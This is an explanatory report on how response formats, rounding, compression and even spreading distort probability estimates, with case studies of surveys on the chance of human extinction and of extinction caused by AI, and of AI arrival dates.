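Ordinary rounding moves some answers up and others down, so it need not change the average much. Near zero, however, it can move answers only up. A person who uses multiples of five but avoids 0, because 0 sounds like "impossible", will report every belief below 2.5% as 5%. If many people did this, the effect would look just like compression. How common this is probably depends on the question. On the depression question, 14.8% of responses were 0 or 100, so many people are willing to use the ends of the scale.

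Manski and Molinari suggested that people may round to keep communication simple or to show that they have only partial knowledge. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 37% and says 40% to be brief leaves out a little information. One who says 40% because they can't choose between 20% and 60% conveys that uncertainty only if the listener recognises 40% as a vague answer.

### Compression under uncertainty

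People who are unsure how to work out an answer tend to give one nearer the middle. Enke and Graeber studied this in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), using experiments with more than 3,000 participants. They use "cognitive uncertainty" to mean a person's doubt about whether they have reached the best answer from the information they have. This differs from doubt about the outcome, since someone can be quite sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads while having no idea how it will land.

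In one of the main experiments, 500 people estimated how likely it was that a computer had chosen one of two bags rather than the other. Each bag held 100 red and blue balls. Participants knew the mix in each bag and the computer's chance of choosing it, and they saw one, three or five balls drawn from the chosen bag. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $10. Suppose the computer has a 5% chance of choosing bag A, which contains 75 red balls, while bag B contains 25, and it draws one red ball. The odds for bag A start at 1 to 19, and the red ball triples them to 3 to 19, so the right answer is about 14%.

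After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the best possible guess lay within one percentage point of theirs. They expressed some doubt about 93% of their answers. Participants with less doubt gave answers fairly close to the correct probabilities, while those with more doubt overestimated the probability of unlikely events and underestimated that of likely ones.

Another 500 people said how much money they would accept in place of a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. When participants reported no cognitive uncertainty, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning raised their valuation by about 7.3% of the prize. At a cognitive uncertainty of 50%, the same increase raised it by about 4% of the prize.

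Enke and Graeber also asked all 1,000 people to estimate the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of American stocks, would be worth less than a given amount a year later. The amounts ranged from $62 to $134, corresponding to historical probabilities between 1% and 99%. Again, less certain people gave answers that varied less with the historical probability. This is weaker evidence than the bag experiment, because participants may have had good reasons to expect the coming year to differ from the past.

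To test whether difficulty causes compression, Enke and Graeber made some of the lottery and bag problems harder without changing the right answer. One version replaced a 10% chance of winning with "(7×6/2 − 11)%". Participants became less certain, and their answers became more compressed. So at least some compression comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from a fixed trait of the person. The experiments don't show whether people deliberately give cautious answers when they notice their doubts or whether confused thinking produces the pattern by itself.

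Averages can also look compressed toward 50% when no individual shifts their estimate that way. If 60% of people give the right answer of 1% and the other 40% choose a number between 0 and 100 at random, the group's average is about 21%. Enke and Graeber point out that this random-choice account predicts nearly the same averages as theirs.

#### A formula for compression

Enke and Graeber describe the average answer as a weighted mixture of the right answer and a default, the answer a person would give without thinking. With a weight of 0.6 on the right answer and a default of 50%, the average answer is 20.6% when the true chance is 1%. It is still about 20% when the true chance is one in a million, which is hard to believe if people have thought about the question. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that real answers respond more strongly to differences near 0% and 100% than this linear formula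 predicts.

Mixing log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem:

reported log-odds = g × true log-odds + (1 − g) × log-odds of the centre

The "true" log-odds are those of the belief or evidence behind the answer, and the centre is the probability toward which answers move. If g is 1, the person reports their belief unchanged, and if g is 0, they always report the centre. A centre of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the second term is zero.

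With g = 0.6 and a centre of 50%, a belief of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. These shrink to −2.76, or odds of about 1 to 16, so the person reports about 6%. A belief of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8, which shrink to −8.3, so the person reports about 1 in 4,000, or 250 times the actual belief.

| Belief or evidence | Reported, centre 50% | Reported, centre 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 61% |
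| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 21% | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 9,600 |

If the centre is 10%, small probabilities still rise, but a belief of 50% falls to 29%. "Compression" usually refers only to movement toward 50%.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. The bag and lottery experiments used base rates and chances of winning between 1% and 99%, so they provide little evidence about how people report a probability of one in a million. It also seems that g is not constant, because participants in both experiments felt more certain when the right answer was near 0% or 100%.

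This makes it risky to run the formula backwards to recover what a forecaster believes. Using the formula this way to push probabilities away from the middle is known as extremizing. If someone reports 6% and the centre is 50%, the implied belief is about 0.4% if g is 0.5, 1% if g is 0.6, and about 3% if g is 0.8. When g is uncertain, a published estimate of the chance of human extinction is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs, and small errors of this kind can add up when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several steps.

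### Spreading probability over the listed possibilities

Someone who knows little about a question may start by giving every possibility the same probability. The answer then depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. The psychologist Craig Fox and his co-authors call this partition dependence. For example, someone estimating the chance that next Sunday will be the hottest day of the week starts from 1 in 2 if they think of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and from 1 in 7 if they think of the seven days.

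Forecasting questions often list the possible answers. Suppose a questionnaire asks when a technology will arrive and offers four periods: before 2030, the 2030s, the 2040s, and 2050 or later (including never). Someone who spreads probability evenly across them gives a 75% chance of arrival before 2050. If the periods were instead before 2050, 2050 to 2074, 2075 to 2099, and 2100 or later (including never), the same person would give a 25% chance.

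Experts can also spread probability too evenly across categories, giving too little to those they think likely and too much to the rest. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a review of ways to obtain probabilities from specialists, lists this among the main biases in such work. Most people don't divide probability perfectly evenly, but their answers lean toward an even split.

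Puzzles with known answers show how strongly people can be drawn to equal chances. If a family has two children and they are not both girls, the chance that both are boys is one in three, because three equally likely combinations remain. Many people say one in two. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* reviews research on this kind of mistake, including a study in which Fox and Jonathan Levav gave a version of the problem to business students with extensive training in statistics. Only 3.3% answered correctly. These puzzles are deliberately misleading, though, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often forecasters make the same mistake.

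Even spreading fits the same formula as compression if the centre is 1/N, where N is the number of possibilities. With two possibilities the centre is 50%, and with five it is 20%. If g is again 0.6, a person who believes an event has a 1% chance reports about 6% for a yes-or-no question but about 3.5% when the event is one of five on a list. Enke and Graeber cite work by Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney, who found that 1/N describes the centre well in people's estimates of probabilities and frequencies. In an earlier version of their paper, Enke and Graeber also reported experiments that moved the default.

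The hotel-price study in the previous section may be another example. An even spread over the histogram's 16 ranges would have given an average price of about $400, not far from the $363 estimated by people who saw no anchor.

### When moving toward the middle is correct

A forecaster who knows that their judgment is unreliable should move it toward what is typical of similar cases. Suppose one grant application in ten succeeds, and a reviewer at first thinks a particular application has a 60% chance. If such first impressions are often wrong, the application is probably weaker than it looks, and the reviewer should report something between 10% and 60%.

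How far to move depends on how noisy the impression is. If the true log-odds of different applications follow a bell curve, and so do the errors in the reviewer's impressions, the best estimate comes from the compression formula with

g = variance of true log-odds / (variance of true log-odds + variance of errors)

When the two variances are equal, g is 0.5, and the best estimate is halfway in log-odds between the impression and the typical case. An impression of 60% should then become 29%, and one of 1% should become about 3%.

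The same formula describes both a bias and a sound method. It gives good estimates when g reflects how reliable the forecaster's judgment is and the centre is a sensible prior, the probability they would give before considering the details of the case. The reviewer who goes from 1% to 3% has a good reason to move toward the middle of the scale. Moving from 60% to 29% is equally reasonable, though it takes the estimate further from 50%.

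In Enke and Graeber's experiments, 50% was a sensible prior. The chances that the computer would choose bag A were spread evenly around 50%, from 1% to 99%, so a participant who could not do the calculation had no better guess on average and could reasonably lean toward the middle. The participants still made errors, since they had enough information to work out the right answer.

The habit of answering 50% when unsure becomes harmful on questions where the right probability is usually far from 50%. A forecaster who knows only that a disease is rare should expect a small chance of catching it this year. For an unprecedented technology, people may reasonably disagree about which past cases to use and therefore about the prior, but ignorance alone does not justify 50%. If it did, someone equally ignorant about ten rival companies would have to give each a 50% chance of building the technology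 first, and the probabilities would add up to 500%.

### Telling the four processes apart

A single set of answers can rarely show which process produced it. The processes do respond differently to changes in the question:

| Process | Typical pattern | What should change the answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know" | A spike at exactly 50 | Showing the response options, or asking whether the number is a real estimate |
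| Rounding | Spikes at multiples of 5, 10 or 25 | Asking for the exact number, which should be close to the first answer |
| Compression | Small chances too high and large chances too low | Making the problem easier or harder |
| Even spreading | Answers near 1/N | Splitting or merging the listed possibilities |

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether that number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. They hypothesized that people who answered 50% would be more likely than others to say they didn't know, especially if they had little education or difficulty with numbers.

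For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added two follow-up questions to the 2016 Health and Retirement Study. People without dementia first gave the percent chance that they would develop it. The interviewer then asked whether that number was exact or rounded. Anyone who had rounded or approximated could replace it with an exact number or a range.

Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and one in ten ranges was at least 80 points wide. Of those who had a single number in mind, almost a third had rounded it in their first answer. If the survey had stopped there, all of these people would have appeared to have a precise belief.

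People's first answers were higher than their follow-up answers for small probabilities and lower for large ones. Some of this apparent compression went away when people could be more exact. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the second answer as the person's real belief, which is reasonable for someone who changes 10% to 8%. It is less clearly reasonable for the sizeable group whose range excluded their first number, since they may have formed a new opinion while answering.

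Giustinelli and colleagues found no link between first answers of 0, 50 or 100 and wider ranges, which suggests that 50 didn't usually mean "I don't know". But Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, measured rounding differently and classified most of the 50s in his data as very coarsely rounded. The meaning of 50 probably varies with the question and with how used people are to giving percentages, which participants in the Health and Retirement Study have had plenty of practice doing.

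The way people enter their answers also matters a little. Maffioli and Mohanan (2018), in *Touching beliefs*, randomly assigned 300 people in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, to express probabilities with 20 beans or with a touchscreen slider. The two methods gave similar distributions, but slightly fewer people chose values such as 50% with the slider. Stopping a slider at exactly 50 is harder than counting out ten beans, so some people who meant 50 may have landed on 49 or 52, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that slider users thought more carefully.

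Letting forecasters answer with a range helps to separate vague answers from precise ones, but a range can be wide for several reasons. *Capturing richer information*, an argument for letting survey respondents answer with intervals, gives the example of asking someone what number they will roll. They may be unsure because the question doesn't say how many dice they have, or because dice are unpredictable. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a range of 5% to 60% for high-level machine intelligence by 2050 may know little about the technology or may be unsure what would count.

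Follow-up questions are less useful for detecting compression, because people may repeat a compressed belief when asked again. Researchers need either a known right answer, as in the bag experiment, or two versions of the question that differ in difficulty. Only the second is possible for advanced AI, and a change in the answers would show that difficulty affects them but not what the right probability is.

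### What rounding costs in accuracy

Rounding can be harmless if the digits it removes carry no information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 questions from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments in which volunteers predicted political and economic events. An earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), uses 764,448 forecasts because it covers fewer questions.

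Friedman and colleagues wanted to know what intelligence agencies lose by using words instead of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as a favourable assessment.

To measure the loss, the researchers divided the scale into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three equal ranges, for example, a forecast of 90% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each question. The table gives the median increase in the score, where a higher score means less accuracy:

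| Forecasters | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Superforecasters lost by far the most accuracy, and people working alone without training lost the least. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. The researchers also tested the seven unequal ranges that American intelligence agencies have used since 2015, which are narrower at the ends of the scale. With these ranges, superforecasters' median loss of accuracy was only 1.7%.

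The percentages for superforecasters look so large partly because their scores were already very good. A forecaster who says 2% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.0051, which is about 13 times as high but still a tiny error.

Among forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven ranges, rounding to the midpoint of the range improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5%. Rounding moved these confident forecasts toward the middle, turning 1% or 2% into 7.1%. We would expect this improvement if shrinkage is justified for people whose extreme forecasts are often too extreme. However, the average score became 3.4% worse, and superforecasters lost accuracy on both measures.

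The ability to use fine distinctions seems to depend more on practice than on background. Forecasters who had answered more questions, had an hour of training in probability or worked in teams lost more accuracy when the researchers rounded their forecasts. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy. The project assigned training and teams at random, so their effects are more likely to be causal. The link with the number of questions may be partly statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in people who made more forecasts.

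These results do not show what forecasters lose through their own rounding. In the tournament data, 49% of the forecasts were already multiples of 10 and another 25% other multiples of 5. The researchers could make these numbers coarser but could not recover detail the forecasters had left out.

Most of the forecasts also concerned events only weeks or months away, and the average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Nobody has shown that people can make equally fine distinctions about events decades away. For very rare events, the Brier score is a poor measure of how much rounding matters, because it barely separates one small probability from another. A planner who rounds the probability of a disaster from one in 10,000 up to 1% will expect a hundred times as much harm.

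## Percentages, odds and the estimated chance of human extinction

The format in which people answer can change their estimate of a disaster's probability far more than rounding does. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its 2022 tournament to compare experts and superforecasters with people with no special knowledge. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and asked them for percentages. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

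The institute later surveyed the same group again using a different form. The form first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Group | Form of answer | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
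|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, asked again | "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. For a population of eight billion, that reduces the expected deaths from 400 million to about 530.

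The first set of answers had looked normal, since they fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *#200*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says he thinks the result should make anyone who trusts the tournament's figures more cautious, because people who had given similar numbers abandoned them so readily.

The gap is especially striking because the same people answered both times. But everyone answered in the same order, and someone who has said 5% and then gets the same question with a list of rare events may conclude that the researchers thought 5% was too high.

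### Two changes at once

The second survey added the examples and changed the format, and either could have lowered the answers.

The examples may have worked as anchors. Both of the new medians are within a factor of three of the 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president. Karger's team later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are just trying to say "very low", changing the list will change their answers even if their opinions stay the same.

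The format may matter even without examples. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election result, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. One reader made this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), adding that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high. Percentages are also awkward for tiny chances, since a respondent would have to write 1 in 15 million as 0.0000067%.

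The two surveys fill only two of the four cells that an experiment would need:

| | No examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | 1 in 15 million |

To separate the two causes, researchers would randomly assign people to all four cells. If people who answer "1 in X" without examples say about 1 in 20, the examples caused the drop, whereas an answer of 1 in several million would mean the format did. A result in between would mean both contributed. For example, if the median in that cell were 1 in 10,000, the format alone would account for 6.3 of the 13.6 units of log-odds in the whole drop. Another group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether any list of examples lowers the answers or only a list of rare events.

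To find out which answers are closest to the truth, researchers would also have to ask each group about rare risks with known frequencies.

Other estimates give some reason to think the "1 in X" answers were too low. The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and superforecasters gave nearly the same figure. The public's estimate for extinction from all causes, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times smaller. The experts' figure could be too high, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 13 million by 2100. A large impact would not necessarily kill everyone, but a total of 1 in 15 million leaves very little probability for nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

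### How much compression it would take

With a centre of 50%, the compression formula multiplies the log-odds of a belief by g. If the second set of answers were nonetheless people's real beliefs, and the percentage question compressed them from 1 in 15 million (log-odds of −16.5) to 5% (log-odds of −2.9), g would have to be 2.9/16.5, or about 0.18. For the two AI estimates, it would have to be about 0.23.

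A g of 0.18 implies very strong compression. A person would report a 1% chance as 30%, and the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning as about 9%, which is hard to believe of college graduates. With the more moderate g of 0.6 used for illustration in the previous section, a person would report 1 in 15 million as about 1 in 20,000, still far below 5%.

The centre need not be 50%, however. People with no idea how large a risk is may give a number that sounds small. If that number is 5%, the centre is 5% and g can be zero, in which case beliefs of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion are both reported as 5%, and nobody can work backwards from the answer to the belief. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. As he recalls, Khan said she had to be an optimist,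 and then put the chance at around 15%.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts also asks researchers for percentages. In its 2023 survey, each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The first was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause either outcome, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. The median was also 5% for a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

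Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Or the groups may have differed only slightly, with the median jumping from one familiar number to the next.

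The answers seem to bunch at 5%. AI Impacts calculated how the median would change if the least worried 5% of respondents had quit before the extinction questions and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the later one. The true median would then be at the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is also 5%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and that this holds across the question variants. The median has also been at least 5% in every round since 2016 for which AI Impacts has published results. But every variant asked for a percentage, so their agreement is evidence that small changes of wording matter little. It doesn't show whether the response scale affects the answers.

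### Whether the percentage scale produced the experts' figures

The reader who commented on the two formats under the institute's announcement also asked whether high estimates of AI risk are just an artifact of anchoring. People often cite the median AI expert's figure of a few per cent as a reason to take the risk seriously, and the reader asked whether they would be citing 1 in 50,000 if the survey had used odds.

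A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament than among the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by three orders of magnitude, it would become about 1 in 260,000, and if it lowered the experts' 3% by four, it would become about 1 in 330,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form on either group.

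The tournament data offer some support for the staff member's view. Both groups gave very small percentages when they thought the evidence justified them, as with natural extinction. This may not apply to respondents to the AI Impacts survey, who spent about 15 minutes on it, while the tournament participants had several months.

Grace doubts that these researchers say 5% when they mean something much smaller. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5%.

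This is a good answer to the idea that people round to the nearest whole percentage. It is less convincing for people who round to multiples of five and avoid 0, because 5% is then the smallest number they can give. It also assumes that respondents start with a number. In the public survey, the same group's median was 5% on one occasion and 1 in 15 million on another, though it may be hard to see how a tiny chance becomes 5%.

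Grace next points out that many researchers gave figures well above 5%. If 5% means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? The compression formula supports her argument if it has to apply to everyone, because it then gives an implausible account of what researchers think. With g at 0.18, an answer of 10% would stand for a belief of about 1 in 200,000 and an answer of 20% for about 1 in 2,200, but 50% would still mean 50%.

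The low answers could be inflated even if the high ones are not, and this could greatly affect the median. If slightly more than half of the researchers said 5% or less but really meant one in a million, the true median would be one in a million, however high the other answers were. Grace finds such a pattern strange, because it would leave many researchers above 10% and few around 5%. It would be less strange if researchers fell into two groups, one that takes the danger seriously and one that dismisses it.

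The mean would hardly change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the broadest version of the question. People who said 5% or less contributed at most about three percentage points of that, so the mean would still be around 13% if they had all written zero. Estimating expected harm requires the mean, so the objection about tiny beliefs matters little for that purpose. However, a few very high answers can inflate a mean, and those answers may have other problems.

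Grace also argues that if a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who have thought longest about AI should already have come across such examples and lowered theirs. But the researchers who said they had thought most about how machines smarter than people would affect society gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Those who had thought about it little or very little had the same median as the whole group, 5%.

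So 5% is not just the first reaction of people new to the topic. Still, all of these groups were writing percentages, and a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing the risk with lightning. People who find the risk alarming are also more likely to spend time on it, which could hide any tendency for reflection to lower estimates. A later project provides better evidence. The institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, which is low but still 30,000 times the public's figure of 1 in 30 million.

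Grace notes that she knew of only one observation of the format effect, and that "1 in X" answers might be no more reliable than percentages. Both points are fair, and the comparison with asteroids supports the second, but neither shows that researchers believe the chance is 5%. AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, so it could give half of its next respondents a "1 in X" version without examples. That would settle much of this argument.

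### Words and ranges

Surveys that use other answer formats give different results. The research organisation Rethink Priorities first surveyed Americans using verbal answer options. It estimated that 66% of the population would call extinction from AI "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% would say the same for a 50-year period. The survey in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* then asked for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

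The longer period must explain some of the difference between the words and the percentages. It can't explain why the median was more than seven times the 2% in the tournament's public survey, which also asked for percentages for 2100. The two surveys had different surrounding questions and different samples, since the tournament's covered only college graduates.

In March 2026, the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a survey question by choosing among seven labelled ranges. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, using the broadest of the AI Impacts questions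 with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range beforehand and the 60% to 80% range afterwards. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only 35 people changed their answer, 29 of them upward.

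An audience for a book with that title is likely to be worried already. Kestin and Soares also mention the added instruction, the use of ranges and more than two years of progress in AI as reasons why the figures were so far above the researchers' median of 5%. The form divided the scale at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, with the lowest range labelled "very unlikely or impossible" and the middle one "roughly a coin flip".

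Someone who thinks the chance is 4% and someone who thinks it is one in a billion must both choose the first range, because the other six start at 5% or higher. If the audience had split evenly across the seven options, 57% would have chosen 40% or more and the mean would have been exactly 50%. The actual figures before the talk were 57% and 50.5%.

About 61% of people chose the same range again after the event, compared with about 14% expected by chance, so they were not picking at random. The close match with an even spread may be a coincidence, but it means that we can't tell from the survey whether people really believed the chance was near 50% or were influenced by a form whose middle option was 40% to 60%. The organisers could have tested this by giving half of the audience a blank space for a number, or a form with several ranges below 1%.

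The ranges also make the change after the talk hard to interpret. Someone who moved from the first range to the second could have gone from 4% to 6%, or from one in a million to 19%.

### Why a tiny probability needs a strong argument

Ord and colleagues offer a reason to distrust very small numbers wherever they come from. When an expert calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then the probability of the catastrophe is

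P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert has supplied only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also only one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million and accounts for nearly all of the risk, which totals just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure.

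An estimate of one in 1,000 for the chance that an argument is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model applying it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Even simple arithmetic can go wrong when lives depend on it, as when hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug, which happens about 1% to 2% of the time.

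Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling probability estimate. But if the argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that a disaster is nearly certain lowers the estimate. A second, independent argument reduces this effect, because both would have to be flawed.

The formula makes the public's figure of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI hard to justify. Someone who gives that answer but admits a 1% chance that their reasons for confidence are mistaken must also think that the chance of extinction in that case is below 1 in 300,000. People can reasonably accept odds of 1 in many millions for a lottery jackpot because they can count the tickets and the draws follow known rules, but no comparable model exists for AI.

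The possibility of a mistake does not by itself justify the 5% estimate. If the chance of a mistake is 1% and the chance of extinction given a mistake is also 1%, the risk from that source is 1 in 10,000. Reaching 5% would take something like a 50% chance of a mistake and a 10% chance of extinction given one. The formula does not determine which of these inputs are right, and the chance of extinction given a mistake, P(X | not A), is itself a subjective probability, which people may compress or anchor like any other.

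### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

An ordinary probability scale has almost no room for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which cancer specialists marked their estimates on a horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with the scale because it gave them so little to go by. The paper reports that when they had to put several estimates on one line, they appeared to space the marks for visual appeal.

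A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold change the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes one on which an event with probability p scores −log₁₀(p). A certain event scores 0, a 5% chance scores 1.3 and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million would score 7.2.

A logarithmic scale would let people separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, but it would not remove central clustering. A person who marks the middle because they have no idea would report 1 in 100,000 on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10 billion, and 50% on a percentage scale. The end points therefore affect the answer, and researchers would need to try several. They would also have to convert the answers back to probabilities before averaging them to estimate expected harm. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 10 million, the midpoint on the logarithmic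 scale is 1 in 10,000, but the average probability is about 5%.

The "1 in X" format is easier to explain and has a different weakness. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 5 in every 10,000, for chances below 1%. But it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because readers may think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent could make the same mistake and enter a larger X to express a larger risk. Fixing the denominator, for example by asking for a number of chances in 100 million, avoids this, but the number would still be hard to picture. The cancer specialists struggled to imagine even a hundred patients with certain characteristics when the disease was rare.

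Comparison with known risks gives people something more concrete. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, by Morris (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a plan to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than, for instance, the chance of being struck by lightning. This question has the same structure as the standard anchoring experiment. To measure how much the comparison itself shifts people's answers, researchers would have to give some people a much rarer event and others a much more common one.

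Comparisons can still help when people know something about how the two risks relate. In her interview with Karger, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, but it shows that an example of a rare event can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

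Stan Pinsent, a reader of Morris's post, suggested first asking respondents to choose an order of magnitude, for example a chance of 1% to 10% or one of 0.1% to 1%, and then having them narrow it down. Respondents wouldn't need to know anything about lightning, though the first range on the list could become an anchor. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of that risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either number.

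A survey could extend this check by asking each person for both a percentage and a "1 in X" answer. It could then show the two together in the same format, with 5% written as "1 in 20", and ask which one the person stands by and why. People who settle on one number after seeing both have at least considered its size. Those who can't choose have no precise belief for the survey to record, so an analyst should report the whole range between their two answers.

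Changing the response format may affect judgments of relative risk less than it affects absolute estimates. When the public answered in percentages, its median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of its median for extinction from all causes. In the "1 in X" survey it was 50%, although both medians were lower by a factor of more than half a million. This is only weak evidence, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical respondent would give. If the pattern holds up, researchers could learn more by asking which dangers are larger, and by how much, than by asking for the chance of each.

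Researchers can't check any of these methods against extinction itself, but they can test them on risks with known frequencies. In a 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger was encouraged by an experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate estimates of small probabilities than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. A method that works for estimating deaths from bee stings might also work less well for AI, since people have some experience of how often stings kill.

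## How question wording moves the forecast date of advanced AI

Forecast dates depend on the form of the question too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. Half gave the number of years until the chance of feasible HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form), and the other half gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form).

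Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, or by about 2040. The fixed-years group expected a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups' answers.

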